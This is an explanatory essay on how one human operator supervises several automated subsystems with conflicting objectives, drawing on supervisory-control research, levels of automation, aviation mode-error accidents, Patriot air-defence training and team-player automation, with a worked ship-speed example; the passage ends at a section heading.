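# Human control of several automated systems with different objectives

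## Why several automated systems change the operator's job

In many jobs, one person is now in charge of several automated systems. An airline pilot works with an autopilot, a flight management computer and a collision warning system. A ship's officer has a route planner and an engine controller, and a software developer may have several AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little help) working on one product. The operator is the person who directs these systems and is responsible for their combined result. Each system, or subsystem, does one part of the work using its own data, rules and objective.

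Subsystems can each work as intended and still produce a bad result together. For example, one system on a ship may be designed to save fuel and another to save time, but the ship can travel at only one speed at a time. Which aim matters more depends on the purpose of the voyage, which often only the operator knows. The operator therefore has to decide between the systems' aims, whether or not the job was designed that way.

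### Supervisory control

Human factors researchers, who study how people and equipment fit together, call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person plans, instructs, monitors and corrects automation that does the task itself. The name comes from an analogy with managing people, which Sheridan and Hennessy explained in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), the report of a US workshop. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarise the detailed results. Automated subsystems can take the place of the staff. In the strict sense of the term, the computer acts, measures the effect through its own sensors and corrects itself, while the person sets the starting conditions and adjusts them now and then. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to stop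 the doors from closing.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, broke the person's part into tasks. The list in Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, comes down to five:

- plan: decide what the automation should do, with what subgoals, and when it should stop;
- teach: turn the plan into commands or a program that the computer can carry out;
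- monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small changes to its settings;
- intervene: break into the automatic control to stop a task, start another or take over by hand;
- learn: draw from experience whatever will make the next plan better.

In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, the operator does these tasks at different intervals. The operator watches and adjusts in a quick inner loop, intervenes and returns to teaching at longer intervals, and uses what they have learned to change the plan at the longest intervals.

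Dividing the operator's job into five tasks is a convention. Sheridan's 1984 paper listed discovering a failure separately, and his short undated statement *Automation* counted six tasks by separating diagnosis from monitoring. The difference hardly matters with one automatic controller but matters more with several, because an operator who sees a bad result must first work out which subsystem produced it, or whether two sound subsystems produced it together.

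All of these tasks depend on situation awareness: knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. An officer may have only part of this. They may read the ship's speed correctly but miss that at this speed it will arrive late, or see that it will be late but not foresee that the tide will then keep it out of the harbour. Each subsystem's display may help the operator understand its own part of the situation, but the operator still has to put the parts together.

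### From one subsystem to several

Sheridan's 1984 paper already allowed for a single station that coordinates many automatic subsystems. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), an older essay printed in a journal's special issue, lists six stages that begin with direct hands-on control and end with one person supervising several processes. An operator with six subsystems has the five tasks to do for each of them, plus work that a single subsystem never creates. The operator has to know what each subsystem is optimising, carry information from one to another, notice when their plans conflict and decide which aim takes priority.

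Knowing the objectives is difficult because an autonomous subsystem's behaviour depends on more than the operator's last command. The National Research Council's *Automation* (1997), a chapter on air traffic control, pointed out that such automation also responds to sensors and other computers, so its workings can be harder to observe. Citing the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods, the chapter described advanced automation as putting several "agents" into the workplace, which can be strong but silent partners. An operator who forgets which mode a subsystem is in can misread what it does next. The subsystems may also run at different levels of automation, so that one waits for approval while another acts first and reports afterwards.

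Carrying information between subsystems is often clerical work. *Human-Machine Interaction Challenges for Bridge Operations* reports that navigators on ship bridges can end up doing "integration work", an observation that goes back to Margareta Lützhöft and James Nyce in 2008. Modern bridge systems combine more information than older ones, but they may not combine it in the way the navigator's current task requires.

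The same problem is more concentrated in cockpits. *Issues on Combining Human and Non-Human Intelligence*, written by Statler and Connors at NASA's Ames Research Center around 1990, describes pilots who must integrate data from many dissimilar sources, sometimes under great time pressure. In its example, the F-18 fighter, three screens could show 675 acronyms and 177 symbols, with the symbols in four sizes, and the cockpit also had 73 threat, warning and caution indicators. Pilots of civil airliners complained that each automatic device made its own demands on their time. These accounts show that a device that relieves the pilot of one task can itself require some of the pilot's attention, though they don't measure how much a second or third device worsens the problem.

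Clashes can be hard to notice because, as Sheridan and Hennessy observed, activities at different levels of a supervisory system tend to be only loosely connected, which hides them from one another. This separation is efficient in normal operation, but it makes it very difficult for the supervisor to work out the state of the whole system when conditions are abnormal. A subsystem can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Statler and Connors described a racing car that automatically compensated for brake failure. After one brake failed, the extra load helped to bring down a second and a third, and the driver learned of the problem only when the fourth failed. They gave no date or make for the car, so the story is only an illustration, but the mechanism is general. If a fuel controller compensates for a steering fault without alerting the operator, the operator sees two healthy subsystems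 and slightly high fuel consumption.

The operator's remaining duty is to choose between aims. Much writing on people and machines assumes that someone has already made this choice. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), for instance, defines such teaming as a partnership in pursuit of a shared objective. Subsystems with separate objectives do not meet that definition until somebody ranks the objectives. Sheridan's older essay suggested that deciding what is good and what is not might be the one role that people keep in the end.

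The number of pairs of subsystems that can conflict grows faster than the number of subsystems. Each of n subsystems can conflict with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Doubling the number of subsystems from three to six therefore increases the number of pairs fivefold, from 3 to 15.

The formula counts every pair of subsystems, but many pairs will have no conflict. A cabin heater and a radio tuner, for example, have little to conflict over. The formula also misses conflicts that need three subsystems. If three pumps each draw 40% of a generator's output, any two can run together, but all three overload it. Sheridan and Hennessy made the complexity of a system depend on how closely its subsystems are coupled as well as on how many there are, which is the better guide. Six subsystems that share one engine, one fuel tank and one timetable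 may well have potential conflicts in nearly all of their 15 pairs.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a ship must sail 360 nautical miles within 25 hours. The operator learned of the deadline by telephone, and it is in neither subsystem's data. The route planner minimises time and proposes 18 knots, which would take 20 hours. The engine manager minimises fuel and proposes 12 knots, which would take 30 hours.

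Suppose fuel for the trip rises with the square of speed. (By a common rule of thumb, a ship's fuel use per hour rises with the cube of its speed, but a faster ship spends fewer hours at sea, which leaves the square.) Then a slower trip always uses less fuel, and the best speed is the slowest one that still meets the deadline, which is 360 / 25 = 14.4 knots. At that speed, the ship uses (14.4 / 18)² = 64% of the fuel it would use under the route planner's proposal.

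| Speed | Time for 360 miles | Fuel, compared with 18 knots | Arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 knots (route planner) | 20 hours | 100% | 5 hours early |
| 15 knots (midpoint of the two) | 24 hours | 69% | 1 hour early |
| 14.4 knots | 25 hours | 64% | on time |
| 12 knots (engine manager) | 30 hours | 44% | 5 hours late |

Neither subsystem proposes 14.4 knots, although neither has made a mistake. Choosing the better of the two proposals gives 18 knots and wastes more than a third of the fuel. Averaging them gives 15 knots, which is close to 14.4 only because of the numbers in this case. If the deadline moved to 30 hours, the engine manager's proposal would be exactly right, and if it moved to 20 hours, the route planner's would be, although neither subsystem's calculation would have changed.

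The operator also has to give the required speed to both subsystems. If the operator enters 14.4 knots in the route planner but leaves the engine manager in its fuel-saving mode, the ship may run a little slower than planned. If it averages 14 knots for the first ten hours, it covers 140 miles and must average about 14.7 knots over the remaining 220 to meet the deadline. No alarm sounds, because each subsystem is within its own limits, so only someone who knows the deadline and is watching both subsystems will notice that the ship is falling behind.

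If the route planner had an input for the deadline, it could use that and a fuel curve to find 14.4 knots by itself. This is surely the right fix for a fact as simple as an arrival time, but it works only when a designer foresaw which fact would matter. On the next voyage, the right decision may depend on a sick crew member or a cargo that spoils in heavy rolling, and the operator will again have information that the subsystems lack.

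### Where differing objectives come from

Subsystems usually have different objectives because separate teams design them, each to a specification for its own part, and seldom because of carelessness. In formal control theory, a designer writes down an objective function, a formula that scores performance by weighing errors against time, energy and other resources. Sheridan and Hennessy thought that designers of supervisory systems could aspire to this but never fully achieve it. If two teams do manage it, they produce two formulas, and it may be nobody's job to combine them. Statler and Connors complained that automation frequently provides short-term solutions for a subsystem and neglects total performance. Users could point this out, but they are often brought in too late. Seaways' *All hands on tech* (2026), from the Nautical Institute, warned that ship technology designed without seafarers'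 views can add workload, complexity and distraction.

The subsystems also have different sensors. A subsystem can only optimise what it measures, so an engine manager with fuel-flow and temperature readings will give advice about fuel and temperature. Two subsystems with the same aim can still conflict if their sensors differ. For example, one may measure the ship's speed through the water and the other its speed over the seabed. In a two-knot current, the readings can differ by up to two knots even though both are correct.

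Systems that plan over different time horizons can give conflicting advice, and this kind of conflict is harder to see on a display. A controller that protects an engine from overheating looks ahead by seconds or minutes, a voyage planner by days, and a maintenance scheduler by months. Each is right about its own period, but running the engine hard this afternoon may suit the voyage and lead to an overhaul next spring.

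Ownership matters most when the systems belong to different organisations. In air traffic, some computers are on the ground and others are on the aircraft. The National Research Council described two extremes for the future. Ground automation might control flight paths through a data link to the flight deck, or pilots might keep their own distance from other traffic using onboard displays and collision-avoidance systems. Between these extremes, it expected several human and machine agents both on the ground and in the air. An airline has reason to care most about its own flight's time and fuel, while a control centre has to fit that flight in among all the others. Engineers at one organisation have no authority to change the other's objective.

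Operators can't easily solve these problems by stating their priorities in full, once, for every subsystem to use. Sheridan's essay explains that a computer needs some function for deciding what is best before it can recommend the best option, but the people who hold the criteria find it difficult or impossible to say exactly what they are. An officer can easily state a deadline, but it is harder to say how much risk in fog is worth taking to gain an hour, and the officer may only find out when the fog comes down.

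### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Reconciling the subsystems therefore falls to the operator largely by default. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people do such leftover work badly. When designers see the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can, the designers' own errors can become a major source of trouble. The operator is also left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them.

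The operator's remaining tasks are to watch the automation and to take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced process operators change a plant's output with a few well-timed actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and swing around the target. Someone who has spent months watching an automatic controller may have become an inexperienced operator again. But operators have to take over when something is wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, which require more skill than average.

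Knowledge also depends on practice. People best retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors could not be expected to have. Operators also need knowledge of the process's current state, which is the part of her argument closest to situation awareness. Those who control a plant by hand keep in mind predictions and decisions about it more than raw readings, and these take time to develop. Some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator called in by an alarm does not have that time.

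Bainbridge argued that monitoring an automated system is close to impossible for a person. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A more basic difficulty is that the computer is used because it decides faster, and on more variables, than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task". She concluded that if operators must follow the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if this is technically worse.

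She also saw that operators get the least practice in plants whose automation rarely needs help, so these plants may need to spend the most on training. Her remedies included hands-on control for part of each shift and practice on a simulator, though a simulator can't prepare operators for faults that nobody has imagined.

Bainbridge's paper contains almost no original data. She reasons from other people's experiments and from cases such as a plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. The experimental results are mixed. In one pair she cited, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Her argument explains how skill and knowledge decay better than it predicts how often that decay will cause an accident.

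Bainbridge wrote mainly about one automated process at a time. With several subsystems, the tasks left to the operator include resolving conflicts between them, which fits her description of leftover tasks very well. The designer of a route planner is not asked to resolve its conflicts with the engine manager, so nobody automates that task and it falls to the operator. It requires knowing how each subsystem behaves and what its proposals leave out. On most voyages the proposals agree well enough that the operator accepts them and gets no practice at resolving conflicts.

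### Four views and four questions

Engineers and researchers disagree about how to help this operator. Some would keep the human as the supervisor who settles every conflict, and improve the displays and training. Others would build subsystems that work as team members, showing what they are doing and what they will do next, and letting the operator redirect them. A third group would put a coordinator between the operator and the subsystems, software that divides the work and reports back. A fourth would settle conflicts during design, so that the operator rarely faces dissonance, which means receiving conflicting information or commands from two automated systems. These groups differ over how many systems one person can supervise (the fan-out), whether people can tell which system to believe, whether a coordinator leaves the person informed, and what makes a person's control real.

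## The case for the human as supervisor

The view that one person should supervise all the subsystems owes most to Thomas Sheridan, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, and Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot. In their view, designers should decide how much to automate each function, then give the supervisor a manageable workload and displays that show the state of the whole task.

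The main argument for this view is that designers can't foresee every fact that will matter. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, called optimisation programs "notoriously brittle" because they weigh only the measurable variables that designers chose in advance. A route planner usually finds the quickest path, but an accident or storm missing from its data can make that path slow or impassable. The ship's deadline, which reached the officer by telephone, is the same kind of fact. Cummings added that the best answer keeps changing in such settings, so a good answer reached quickly may be more useful than an exact one based on wrong assumptions.

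She therefore divides work between people and machines by how uncertain the work is, building on a scheme by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Holding an aircraft at a set altitude is a skill, a practised response continually corrected by feedback. Looking up the procedure for an engine warning light is following a rule. When no procedure fits, a pilot has to work out a plan from knowledge. Machines do well at skills and rules if their sensors are reliable and surprises are rare. An autopilot holds altitude better than a pilot, partly because people can't concentrate on such a task for long. As uncertainty rises, more of the work should go to the person. When US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines in 2009, the captain chose to land on the Hudson River rather than try for a nearby airport, while the flight computers trimmed the aircraft and calculated its glide speed.

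The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) reached a similar position by studying controllers. Controllers are poor at noticing rare events and at projecting the paths of several aircraft through space and time. But when accurate information stays in front of them, they solve problems well, especially those that need creativity or knowledge from another field. The council wanted automation to compensate for the weaknesses while still letting controllers use these strengths. It also warned against relying on calculated failure rates, since no analyst would have predicted that a construction worker with a digger would cut the power to New York's approach control centre.

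Designers of future ships make the same assumption. Frizell (2024) expects highly autonomous warships to largely run themselves, while a small crew keeps certain decisions for ethical reasons or because operations are complex.

Lists of what people do better than machines go out of date, however. A famous 1951 list, drawn up by a committee led by the psychologist Paul Fitts, rated machines poor at recognising patterns, which is no longer true. The argument from missing information has lasted better, because even a more capable route planner can't use a deadline that nobody has given it. But this argument supports human supervision only where the person has information that the machines lack.

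### Ten levels of automation

Designers who want to choose how much to automate need a way to describe the options. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, provided one while reviewing the remote control of underwater vehicles. Their scale has ten levels of automation. At level 1, the person does everything without help, and at level 10, the computer does everything and ignores the person. Three levels from the middle, in the wording that later authors use, show how the scale works:

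- Level 5: the computer suggests one action and carries it out if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out.
- Level 7: the computer acts and then has to inform the person.

These levels differ most when the person does nothing. Suppose the engine manager selects a lower speed while the officer is on the telephone. At level 5, the ship keeps its speed until the officer responds. At level 6, it slows when the time for a veto runs out, and at level 7, it slows immediately. An operator with several subsystems is always leaving most of them unattended, and the level determines what those subsystems do in the meantime.

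### A separate level for each function

A single level of automation describes most systems badly. A weather service, for example, may collect and analyse data with no human help but leave every decision to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Designers choose a level for each function separately.

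The National Research Council had taken a step in this direction two years earlier by separating information from decisions. Its chapter listed several ways to automate the handling of information, such as filtering it, combining it into more useful figures, attaching confidence estimates and checking one sensor against another. These can ease the operator's work without taking away any decisions, though a filter that hides data leaves the operator with less information for those decisions than one that only dims it.

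The council advised lower levels of automation for decisions with more uncertain outcomes. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable results and little risk, so a computer can do it. The outcome of an instruction to a pilot is less certain, because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply.

Parasuraman and colleagues say designers should first consider whether a proposed level of automation would leave the operator overloaded, unaware of the situation, too trusting or out of practice. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a failure would do. Parasuraman and colleagues accept that keeping a person actively involved may mean giving up some of the performance that full automation could achieve in theory.

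For the ship, a reasonable set of choices might look like this.

| Function | Route planner | Engine manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | High: collects position, charts and forecasts | High: reads fuel flow and temperatures |
| Analysing it | High: calculates the arrival time at each speed | High: calculates the fuel needed at each speed |
| Deciding | Level 2: offers every safe speed | Level 2 for the ship's speed, level 7 for an overheating engine |
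| Acting | High: steers the route the officer has approved | High: adjusts the engine to hold the speed the officer has set |

Level 2 suits the choice of the ship's speed because the computer offers the officer all the options. At level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. Narrowing the options saves time and does little harm when there is only one subsystem, but two subsystems would each narrow them by their own objective, and both could leave out the best speed for the voyage. For example, if that speed is 14.4 knots, the route planner might shortlist 16, 17 and 18 knots, and the engine manager 12, 13 and 14.

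Level 2 gives the officer more to read, so the supervisory view depends on displays. One screen could show arrival time and fuel use against speed. The officer would find the deadline on it, read off the slowest speed that meets it, and see how much more fuel any extra margin would take. Both subsystems could operate without information about the telephone call.

If the engine overheats, however, it makes sense to let the engine manager slow it first and alert the officer afterwards, because the manager measures temperature well and damage may follow within seconds. But in a narrow channel, a sudden loss of power could do more harm than a hot engine, so the right level of automation depends on where the ship is.

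### Levels that change during the work

Adaptive automation deals with this by changing the level of automation while people are working. A change may follow an event, such as entering a channel, or a rise in the operator's workload. Depending on the design, either the operator or the computer makes the change. A computer that responds to workload needs some measure of the operator's condition, and *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) treats classifying that condition as a research field of its own.

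The approach has some experimental support. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defence, cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues in which adaptive automation gave better performance than a fixed division of work. They also describe a simple working example, the Patriot air defence missile system, which an operator can switch between semi-automatic and automatic modes. Sheridan calls this trading control. He distinguishes it from sharing control, in which the person and the computer control different parts of the task at the same time. An officer with several subsystems may share control with one while trading it with another.

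The officer then has to keep track of every subsystem's current level. If each subsystem can run at any of three levels, two subsystems have 3² = 9 possible combinations and six have 3⁶ = 729. Only one combination applies at any moment, but any subsystem can change it. If the route planner moves from level 5 to level 6 without the officer noticing, the officer may ignore its next proposal, believing that this refuses it, and the planner will turn the ship anyway.

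Subsystems that respond to workload can also interfere with one another. If two of them detect that the officer is overloaded, both may take over tasks. The officer's workload then falls, both hand the tasks back, and the officer is overloaded again. This can happen even if each subsystem's rule is sensible, because both are changing the workload they respond to.

The closest evidence of what such confusion can do comes from aviation, where an aircraft's software sometimes changes mode without a command from the pilot. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) linked mode errors to these automatic changes and to displays that fail to catch the pilot's attention. Near Strasbourg in January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 tried to set their descent angle, but the autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.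 The aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

At Nagoya in April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The automation used the pitch trim to climb while the pilots used the elevator to continue down. They didn't discover what was opposing them, and the design at the time didn't let them override the autopilot by pushing against it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Both crews misjudged the mode of a single aircraft's automation, and at Nagoya a pilot had triggered the change himself. The accidents show how much damage one unnoticed mode can do, but not how often several subsystems with independent levels would cause trouble.

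A drop in the level of automation causes a different problem, because the person may have to take over suddenly. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose that the automation should consult the person when its autonomy degrades. It would monitor what the person is doing, choose a suitable time and present the problem in the terms the person is using, such as goals instead of detailed plans. With several subsystems, this would work only if they took turns, because they could otherwise all choose the same quiet moment to consult the person.

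A simpler remedy is to let only the operator change levels of automation, except in emergencies the designers have listed. This ensures that the operator knows about nearly every change. It also gives up some of the benefit of adaptive automation, since an overloaded operator may be too busy to ask for help.

### The dispute over levels

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who study teams of people and robots, object to the whole approach. They argue that levels describe who does what, but not how the parties depend on each other while doing it. The table for the ship, for example, assigns every function sensibly but doesn't show that the engine manager must receive the speed the officer chose, or that the officer must be able to see whether that has happened. If the officer tells only the route planner, the ship will arrive late even if every cell in the table is correct.

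David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, reviewed several other objections to levels in the opening paper of a journal's special issue. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, these include that designers should never use some of the levels and that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber also suggested that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed in their reply. They wanted researchers to spend less time on constrained, artificial tasks and more on the problems that designers of real systems face. Another objection is that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, although a display that does more of the calculation can give the officer more control.

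Defenders reply that the critics expect too much of an analytical tool. Cummings wrote that the levels were "never intended to be rigid design criteria". In her view, they showed engineers with little training in human behaviour the range of possible designs and gave them a language for comparing those designs. The National Research Council had also described its scales as qualitative and relative, so the step from level 4 to level 5 need not equal the step from 8 to 9.

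Recent work on requirements supports both sides in part. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements, collected from 14 standards, reports and papers, into six broad categories. The categories are not based on levels of autonomy, because levels describe general modes of collaboration and engineers need concrete requirements. But in one of the paper's examples of control and coordination, a human sets the robot's automation levels. Engineers apparently still find levels useful when someone has to choose a setting, even if they specify the rest of the teamwork differently.

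The defenders' reply is fair, but if levels are only a tool for analysis, designers need some other method to find the connections between functions. A careful designer might keep those connections in mind for one subsystem, but when there are several, the connections cause much of the difficulty, and the four-function model has no place to record them.

### What happened when air defence crews became supervisors

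According to the Army report by Hawley and colleagues, operators had to become supervisors because threats arrived too fast for manual control. Early air defence crews fired guns at whatever threatened them. The Patriot system, which the Army introduced in the early 1980s, has built-in decision-making logic and can run an engagement automatically while the operator monitors it. By the report's account, it successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in this mode in both Gulf wars. It also misclassified radar tracks and fired on friendly forces at a rate the report calls unacceptable, particularly during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

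Between May and September 2004, Hawley and colleagues combined earlier research on automation with the findings of the Army's boards of inquiry into the friendly-fire incidents and with their own observations of training. They did not run an experiment, report error rates or compare groups of crews. Their criticisms of the training rest on direct observation and on the inquiries, while most of what they wrote about vigilance comes from studies in other settings.

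The boards of inquiry found that training had contributed to the incidents, and criticised it because it "emphasize[d] rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Crews learned to respond to a given display with a given action. The report describes the same pattern. Trainees had classroom lessons on facts and rules, then simulator sessions on which buttons to press. They got little practice in the step between, working out what they should do from their knowledge and the current situation. Drills suit tasks such as setting up the equipment, but the supervisor's job during an air battle is largely to make those decisions.

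The report repeats the half-hour limit on vigilance that Bainbridge cited, and adds that automation can give the operator more components to monitor. Crew members also talk to each other less when machines do more of the work, so their coordination may have weakened by the time they need it. The report also cites experiments by Ericka Rovira, Parasuraman and a colleague showing that the more reliable an automated aid is, the more harm it does when it fails. This fits Bainbridge's view that operators of the most reliable plants may need the most training.

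The report makes recommendations on both design and training. Designers should leave operators with a coherent set of tasks, test the division of work early and expect a period of correction once crews start using the system. Operators should always be able to see the results of their actions and know whether they or the computer are responsible for the next one. Automation should be optional and work in a way operators can follow.

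The paper recommends that operators learn manual operation before automatic operation, so that they have some basis for judging what the machine does. Crews then need realistic scenarios, a review after each exercise and enough time to develop expertise. The paper proposes spreading this training over a career, starting with monitoring and intervention and ending with planning, with periods of real work in between.

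These measures are plausible, but the report can't show that they would have prevented the incidents. The system misclassified the tracks, and a better-trained operator would still have had to notice the error and act in time.

Hawley and colleagues concluded that supervision works when a skilled operator stays in "somewhat continuous and meaningful interaction" with the system. They acknowledged that this seems to contradict a common purpose of automation, freeing the operator from moment-to-moment work. Expertise makes the two easier to reconcile, because skilled people stay aware of a situation with less effort and regain that awareness faster after an interruption. But Patriot crews needed this expertise for one weapon system, while a ship's officer would need it for each subsystem and for conflicts between them. Training would therefore have to include scenarios in which every subsystem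 is working properly and the ship will still be late.

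## The case for automated systems that work as team members

Training of that kind would help the officer, but another group of researchers would change the subsystems themselves. The group includes the psychologist Gary Klein; Sarter and Woods, who study how pilots work with cockpit automation; and Bradshaw, Johnson, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. They argue that people and machines fail together mainly because the machines don't show what they are going to do, don't anticipate what others need and are hard to redirect. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, added that many combinations of people and automation work adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate poorly. If so, an accident that looks like human error may be the one time a person's improvisation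 failed.

### Automation surprises on the Airbus A320

Much of the evidence for this view comes from cockpits. Pilots have mode awareness when they know what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Without it, they may experience an automation surprise, in which the automation does something unexpected or fails to do something expected. Early studies of these surprises covered only the first airliners with "glass cockpits", which shared a similar approach to automation. Woods and Sarter (1997), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, therefore studied the Airbus A320, whose automation was more complex and had more autonomy and authority. They collected pilots' accounts of surprises, and asked the pilots how they monitored the automation and what they thought of the A320's unusual flight controls.

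Woods and Sarter (1998) later brought this work together with their other cockpit studies in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. Some surprises begin with a pilot's mistake, such as an entry meant for a different mode, and others with the automatic mode changes that Olson described. The crew seldom notices either from the displays, and usually notices when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started to descend, or through its target altitude without levelling off. By then they may have little time to recover.

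According to the report, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without a command just before, the crew doesn't fully understand how the automation works, and the displays give weak feedback about what it will do next. Adding subsystems makes the first condition more likely. For example, if the ship's officer changes the route, the route planner may send a new arrival time to the engine manager, which then increases power without any command from the officer. If the officer doesn't know that the two subsystems exchange arrival times, and no display shows it, the extra power will be a surprise.

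Full-mission simulations of the A320 gave similar results. Mode errors and surprises still occurred on this more advanced aircraft, and there seemed to be more situations in which crews could intervene late or not at all. Greater autonomy and tighter links between the aircraft's systems may explain this.

Pilots' accounts show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) estimates the frequency from a survey of 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands, who described the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Each pilot had about three surprises a year, or roughly one per hundred flights, since the median pilot flew 28 flights a month. In 90% of cases, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. Surprises therefore seem routine and mostly harmless, although the survey could not include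 surprises that nobody noticed or accidents that killed the crew.

The survey's findings on what causes surprises are harder to interpret. Pilots could name more than one cause, and 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong manual entry and 19% a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. Only 12% named too much trust in the automation. The survey paper treats most "malfunctions" as misunderstandings, because aviation systems rarely fail, and concludes that surprises come from complex situations more than from complacent pilots. This may be right, but it sets aside what the pilots reported.

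When Woods and Sarter showed designers evidence of such breakdowns, some replied that the system had "performed as designed" and that the human had behaved erratically. Other people blamed too much automation. Woods and Sarter rejected both explanations because each treats the person and the machine as separate components, one of which must have failed. The designers' reply is even less useful when there are several subsystems, because the ship can run late even if they all perform as designed.

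### What joint activity requires

In 2004, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw, Hoffman and Feltovich listed ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They drew on the idea of joint activity, an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating. The idea comes from the linguist Herbert Clark, who compared playing a solo with playing a duet. The notes may be the same, but a duet player must also follow the other player and be easy to follow. Five of the challenges matter most to an operator with several subsystems: shared goals, predictability, directability, attention and the effort of coordination.

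People who work together usually have an unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals. Klein and colleagues called this agreement the Basic Compact. It commits each person to sometimes setting aside their own short-term goals, and to warning the others before dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital, for example, may turn on the emergency lights to warn other drivers that the car will no longer behave as they expect. In the same way, an automated engine manager would have to accept a speed that uses more fuel than its optimum, and alert the others if it could no longer hold that speed.

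Klein and colleagues doubted that any automation available or foreseeable in 2004 could fully enter such an agreement. They thought future agents might take part as a young child or a novice does, understanding events literally and missing nuance. That comparison looks dated now that AI agents built on language models can discuss a goal in ordinary words. But an agent can acknowledge a new goal and still act on its old objective, so the operator needs to see its behaviour change. Klein and colleagues also wanted agents to be able to renegotiate goals when the situation changes, and they criticised planning software that takes in a fixed set of goals and produces one supposedly complete plan.

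Each party must also be able to predict the others well enough to plan its own actions. People do this easily with simple machines but are reluctant to trust complex ones. Klein and colleagues found it ironic that adapting to its operator may make a machine less predictable, and so make the operator hesitate to adapt to it. Two adaptive subsystems could make this worse. For example, a route planner might learn that the engine manager tends to run slow and start adding half a knot to its requests, while the engine manager learns that the requests are high and starts reducing them. The officer could then no longer tell what speed a request for 14.4 knots would produce.

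The operator has to be able to redirect the automation as priorities change. One method Klein and colleagues described is to set policies, which are explicit limits on what a system may do. People can change a policy while the system is running, without rewriting code. A single policy can cover several subsystems. For instance, before entering a narrow channel, the officer could forbid all of them to change the ship's speed without approval. This is much quicker than finding the right setting in each subsystem, provided that they all accept policies in the same form.

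Team members also direct each other's attention. In an army exercise that the researchers observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so the technology left him with the extra clerical job of calling to check.

Automated systems usually draw attention with an alarm set at a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues considered this a poor solution because such alarms tend to sound too early or too late. Suppose, for example, that an alarm sounds when the ship is five miles behind where it would be at a steady 14.4 knots. Halfway through the 25 hours, this is a minor problem, because the ship has 185 miles left and needs only 14.8 knots to arrive on time. With one hour left, it would need 19.4 knots, which is faster than even the route planner proposed. An alarm based on the speed needed to arrive on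 time would be more useful than one based on distance.

Every signal takes time and effort to send, read and answer, so all parties have to keep both low. Woods and Sarter described an "escalation principle", under which greater trouble or a faster pace requires more monitoring and communication. A machine that is awkward to work with therefore needs the most attention when its operator is busiest. On a ship, a storm can affect the route, the engine load and the arrival time at once. If six subsystems each send the officer one message every ten minutes, a message arrives every 100 seconds on average. If the storm triples the rate, one arrives about every 33 seconds.

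Making each subsystem more communicative can help an operator who has one of them but overwhelm an operator who has six, which is a serious problem for the whole approach. Klein and colleagues recognised the danger of flooding people with minor messages, but their list of challenges does not specify which messages an engineer should leave out.

### Coactive design, step by step

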